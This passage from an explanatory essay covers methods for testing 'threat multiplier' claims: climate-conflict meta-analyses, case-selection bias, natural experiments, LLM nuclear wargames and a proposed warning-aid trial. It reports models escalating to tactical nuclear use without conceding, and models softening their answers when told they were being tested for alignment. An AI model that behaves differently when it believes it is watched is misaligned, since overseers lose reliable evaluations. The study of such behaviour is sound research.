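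They measured changes in climate in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical departure from a place's average. By their median estimates, one standard deviation of extra heat or more extreme rainfall raises violence between individuals by 4 per cent and conflict between groups by 14 per cent. A country with a 10 per cent chance of group conflict in a normal year would have an 11.4 per cent chance in a year one standard deviation hotter, which is a multiplier of 1.14.

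Of the 30 studies of conflict between groups, 21 found an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only one of the other nine could rule out an increase of more than 10 per cent. The remaining eight could not distinguish a substantial effect from none, so they are weak evidence against the claim.

### Two nearly identical averages

Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014) objected in *One effect to rule them all?* that the reviewed studies were not independent. Of the 22 studies on modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and this overlap made the average look more precise than it was. The review also mixed land seizures with civil wars, and local heatwaves with climate cycles that span the Pacific. It left out many studies that had revisited an earlier question, and it often used only the climate measure with the strongest effect.

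The critics redid the analysis for civil conflicts alone. They included all the main climate measures and used the previous period's weather so that the cause came before the effect. Their median estimate was a 3.5 per cent increase in risk, and they could not exclude large effects in either direction.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that their result held even if the data behind every pair of studies had a correlation of 0.7. They calculated that the evidence would become inconclusive only if they had missed more than 80 studies, each as unfavourable as the least favourable one they had. They also found mistakes in the critics' code, including a command that dropped a large temperature effect because it treated "TI" and "ti" as different names. After correcting such errors, but keeping the critics' choice of studies and timing, they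 got an increase of 3.9 per cent.

The two teams' averages were now almost the same, yet one called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it statistically significant. Much of this disagreement arose because Buhaug and colleagues had reported the range that covered most of the individual effects, while Hsiang and colleagues reported the uncertainty in the average. Hsiang's team illustrated the difference with a sample of 100 people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The average age is about 50, and a statistician can be fairly confident of it to within six years, even though the sample includes a child of 4 and a woman of 96.

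Hsiang and colleagues were right that the average effect can be distinguishable from zero even when effects vary widely. But the range matters more to a government that wants to know about its own country. Buhaug and colleagues pointed out that the 2013 study's supplement gave a range, allowing for differences between studies, from a fall of 7.8 per cent to a rise of 40.1 per cent. AI could similarly raise the risk of war on average and still lower it in a particular crisis.

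In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) conceded a minor coding error but stood by their main concerns. The bad-tempered argument was possible only because the original team had published its data and code. Many estimates of AI's effect rest on expert judgement, which a critic cannot rerun in this way.

More data have since brought the estimate down. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) reported that one standard deviation of extra heat increased conflict between groups by a median of about 5 per cent across 47 studies. That is roughly half the 10 per cent they gave as the comparable figure from 2013. This evidence supports the original team's claim that the average effect is above zero and the critics' suspicion that the first estimate was too high.

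The revision makes a large difference to projections. In 2013, Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Warming of four standard deviations would raise the risk by 69 per cent if each one multiplied it by 1.14, but by 22 per cent if the multiplier were 1.05. Both figures assume that people respond to lasting warmth as they do to one hot year, although they might adapt, or the strain might build up. Burke and colleagues found that estimates covering longer periods tend to be larger, which suggests that people do not adapt automatically.

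### When the rain fails and nobody fights

A threat multiplier, by definition, works through other causes. Evidence that heat raises violence on average does not show that heat is a threat multiplier, because heat might raise violence equally everywhere. Researchers also have to find out where the effect is strong and where it is weak or absent.

Burke and colleagues collected several such findings. Poor rainfall triggers conflict in Indonesia, but not in areas with good irrigation. In Mexico, high temperatures had less effect on homicide after the government expanded a cash-payment programme for poor families. A scheme that guaranteed work to rural Indians weakened the link between the monsoon and violence. In West Africa, low rainfall pushes herders onto farmland and leads to clashes, but the effect is smaller where herders have more political power.

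Across Africa, the team found that hot years raise conflict far less in richer countries. They divided the continent into squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and recorded whether each square had a conflict in each year over about three decades. This gave about 75,000 observations, but they are not all independent, because neighbouring squares often have the same weather and are affected by the same war.

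Like any interaction, the finding about income can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a multiplier. If poor areas have a 10 per cent chance of conflict in a year and rich ones 2 per cent (invented figures), a hot year that multiplies both by 1.05 adds 0.5 percentage points in poor areas and 0.1 in rich ones. The Indonesian result does not depend on this choice if irrigation removes the effect entirely, rather than leaving one too small for researchers to detect.

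Findings like these are why the political scientist Josh Busby, one of Buhaug's co-authors, wanted to retire the phrase "threat multiplier". Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, accepted that the phrase had been useful in 2007 for establishing a link between climate and security. He argued that research had since progressed and that descriptions of the risks and remedies should too. An Indonesian official can act on the claim that drought leads to violence where fields have no irrigation, because she knows what to build, but she can't act on the claim that drought multiplies threats. The more specific claim is also easier to test, because it should fail where fields are irrigated. A claim about AI could be specific in the same way, for instance that AI-assisted attacks lead to deaths at hospitals that cannot work on paper.

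### Syria, and studying only the wars

A severe drought struck Syria in the late 2000s, and an uprising that became a civil war began in 2011. In one widely repeated account, the drought ruined farmers in the north-east, they moved to crowded cities, and their discontent fed the revolt. Critics reply that the government had also cut diesel and fertiliser subsidies and had mismanaged water for years, and that there is little evidence that migrants led the first protests.

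More detail about Syria can show whether each step happened, such as whether displaced farmers joined the protests, but not how often drought leads to war. For that, researchers also need to study droughts that passed peacefully and wars that began without drought. Suppose six of 30 countries with a drought go to war, and so do six of 30 countries without a drought. Drought makes no difference in this example, but a researcher who visited only the six countries with both drought and war would hear about failed harvests in all of them.

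Case studies of AI have the same weakness. The break-in at Hugging Face became known because something went wrong. To judge how much AI agents raise the risk of break-ins, an analyst would also need to know how many similar tests ended without one, and companies have little reason to publish those tests.

### What AI research has instead of weather

Governments, companies and criminals choose when to use AI, often because of the outcome researchers want to explain. A state that expects a war may buy AI for its army. If war follows, the purchase will seem to have contributed even if it made no difference. A model with place and year effects doesn't solve this, because the state's expectations changed in the same year as its purchases.

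Researchers could study interruptions to AI services that happen for reasons unrelated to the harm they are measuring. In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected. Since crime didn't affect the timing, researchers could compare fraudulent emails in Italian before, during and after the gap with those in other languages. However, criminals could get round the block, and four weeks is a short time. Researchers could also use failures at AI companies' data centres, but most last only hours, which might be long enough to study the number of malicious messages but not the chance of a war.

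Even with a good interruption, researchers would have to check whether AI adds harm or only brings it forward. If attacks were ten above their usual level in the month after a new model appeared, then six below it the next month because gangs had already hit the easiest targets, the net increase would be four. The other six attacks would only have happened earlier. Hsiang and colleagues accounted for this possibility by adding together the effects of the current year's weather and the previous year's.

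Climate researchers can also measure the cause they study consistently over time. Weather stations recorded temperatures in both 1990 and 2019, and thirty-five degrees was equally hot in both years. No comparable record exists of how much criminals or armies use AI, and a model from 2026 is a very different tool from one released in 2023.

### Older crises

Historians can supply the long records that AI research lacks. Hsiang and colleagues included a study of Nile floods and political instability in Egypt from 641 to 1438, and another of drought, flood and peasant rebellion in China from 1470 to 1900. Records as long as the Egyptian ones could in principle show that a once-in-50-years disaster had become twice as frequent. Peter Turchin, whose theory of unrest Bales drew on, helped to found Seshat, a databank for comparing past societies.

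Such records could test part of the argument that compounding crises lead to collapse. If overlapping stresses are especially dangerous, societies that suffered a drought while their elites were fighting each other should have collapsed more often than we would expect from the separate effects of drought and elite conflict.

This is hard to test because stresses rarely overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a databank covers 200 periods, with a drought in a fifth of them and, independently, a divided elite in a fifth. Only about eight periods will have both. If societies collapse in 10 per cent of periods with neither stress and 20 per cent of periods with only one, adding the effects predicts a 30 per cent chance of collapse with both, and multiplying them predicts 40 per cent. Over eight periods, that means 2.4 expected collapses or 3.2. Eight cases are too few to tell which prediction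 is right, especially when historians may disagree about whether a particular society collapsed.

A databank also has to include quiet periods. If it lists only crises, it may show why some ended worse than others, but not how often societies came through the same stresses without one. Quiet periods are harder to find in surviving sources, since a chronicler had more reason to write about a drought if a revolt followed it.

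None of these records covers AI. A finding that drought and a divided elite often brought down agrarian states would make Bales's account of weakening institutions more plausible, but it would not show that AI divides elites, or that a state with central banks and modern hospitals would fail in the same way.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can put AI itself into a simulated crisis and run the simulation many times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

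At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2's play a great deal. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly because its opponents exploited its restraint. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and escalated much further in them. Those games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look far more cautious than it proved to be.

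The game also contained a small example of compounding. Payne programmed occasional accidents that pushed a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher than the player intended. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident escalated an already extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. The same accident would have done much less if the chosen action had been lower on the scale.

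These results show how models behave under Payne's rules, which favoured aggression. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a player that noticed how territory changed hands had little reason to concede. Payne suggested that training might make models unable to give in, or that they might treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. To find out whether either explanation is needed, he would have to rerun the game with rules that sometimes reward compromise.

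Other experiments also produced escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models each played eight countries, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when it happened.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a language model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to order a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added "You are tested for alignment with human values", and the average fell for every model.

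The sentence also changed what the models responded to. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. A government that told an AI adviser it was being tested could therefore get a misleadingly peaceful result, though Chupilkin did not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone.

None of this shows how states would behave. Payne wrote that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic worry is that models will advise the people who make those decisions, who could ignore the advice or trust it too much. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with people by giving the models the same briefings and choices as human participants in training exercises. That comparison is useful, but to measure AI as a multiplier, researchers have to compare people who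 have AI advice with people who do not.

### Forecasts with only one outcome

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens. A pair of them can express a multiplier, such as the fivefold rise in the biological-risk survey described earlier.

Researchers can score forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent, and none occurs. Their scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, and the difference is far too small to show who understood the risk better. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic.

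The multiplier itself is even harder to score, because events can test only one of the two forecasts, the one about the world that exists. A forecaster could get that one right and the other badly wrong without anyone finding out.

Experiments avoid this problem. Parry and colleagues could check people's predictions about both groups in Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI and novices without it. Forecasters could make similar predictions about any planned trial, and their record would show how accurately they judge AI's effects, as well as how accurately they predict events.

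To test forecasts about the largest risks, researchers have to rely on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Those 38 questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

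This is a reason not to dismiss either group's long-run view on the grounds that the other forecasts better. The institute also wanted to know whether people who forecast near-term questions accurately tend to hold a particular view of existential risk. Any such link would be hard to interpret, because someone who always expects things to stay much the same will score well in ordinary years and fail only when something drastic changes. A good short-run record shows that a forecaster is careful with evidence, but not that she has any about events without precedent.

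### A plan for testing an AI warning aid

Maas and colleagues worried that AI in nuclear command could leave leaders less time to notice that a warning is false. The following plan, in which all the numbers are invented, would test one version of that claim on people.

The claim is that an AI aid makes teams more likely to attack on a false alarm, and that this effect is much larger in a tense crisis than in a calm period. To test it, researchers would recruit 400 teams of three, ideally people with military or diplomatic experience, and randomly assign 100 to each of the four conditions in the table. Every team would receive a warning of a missile attack and have up to thirty minutes to respond. Half would have an AI system that summarises the warning data and recommends an action. Researchers would record whether each team orders an attack before it learns that the warning was false. The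 table gives the share of teams expected to do so if the claim is true.

| | Without the AI aid | With the AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 10% | 15% |
| Tense crisis | 20% | 45% |

The aid adds 5 percentage points in calm periods and 25 in tense ones, so the predicted interaction is 20 points. When tension and the aid are both present, adding their separate effects would give 25 per cent and multiplying them would give 30 per cent. The prediction of 45 per cent exceeds both, so nobody can defend or dismiss the claim afterwards by switching between adding and multiplying.

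Next, the researchers work out how far chance could move the result. The standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) over the four cells, divided by the number of teams in each, where p is the share of teams that attack:

√((0.09 + 0.1275 + 0.16 + 0.2475) / 100) ≈ 0.079

or about 8 percentage points. Allowing a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction gives a margin of 1.645 × 7.9, or 13 points. Before the first exercise, the researchers would publish this rule:

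- If the measured interaction is above 13 points, the result supports the claim that the aid does more harm in a tense crisis.
- If it is below 7 points, the result refutes the claim that the interaction is at least 20 points.
- Anything in between leaves the question open.

If the claim is true, the study has about an 81 per cent chance of supporting it and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refuting it. If the aid has no extra effect in a crisis, the study also has about an 81 per cent chance of refuting the claim. A believer and a sceptic could therefore both agree to the test in advance.

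Several details come from the mistakes and disputes of earlier research. Neither the teams nor the AI should know what the study is about, since Chupilkin's models changed their answers when he told them what his was about. The rules must not reward attacking, as Payne's may have done. Teams should also take part in exercises where the warning is real, so that they cannot assume every alarm is false. The researchers should use one version of the AI throughout and publish their data and code so that critics can look for errors.

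A refutation would apply only to this aid and this size of effect, so a different aid might still be dangerous. The aid could also make teams less likely to attack by helping them spot the false alarm. Volunteers face no real consequences for ordering a simulated strike, so researchers should repeat some of the exercises with people who have worked in real warning centres and see whether they respond differently.
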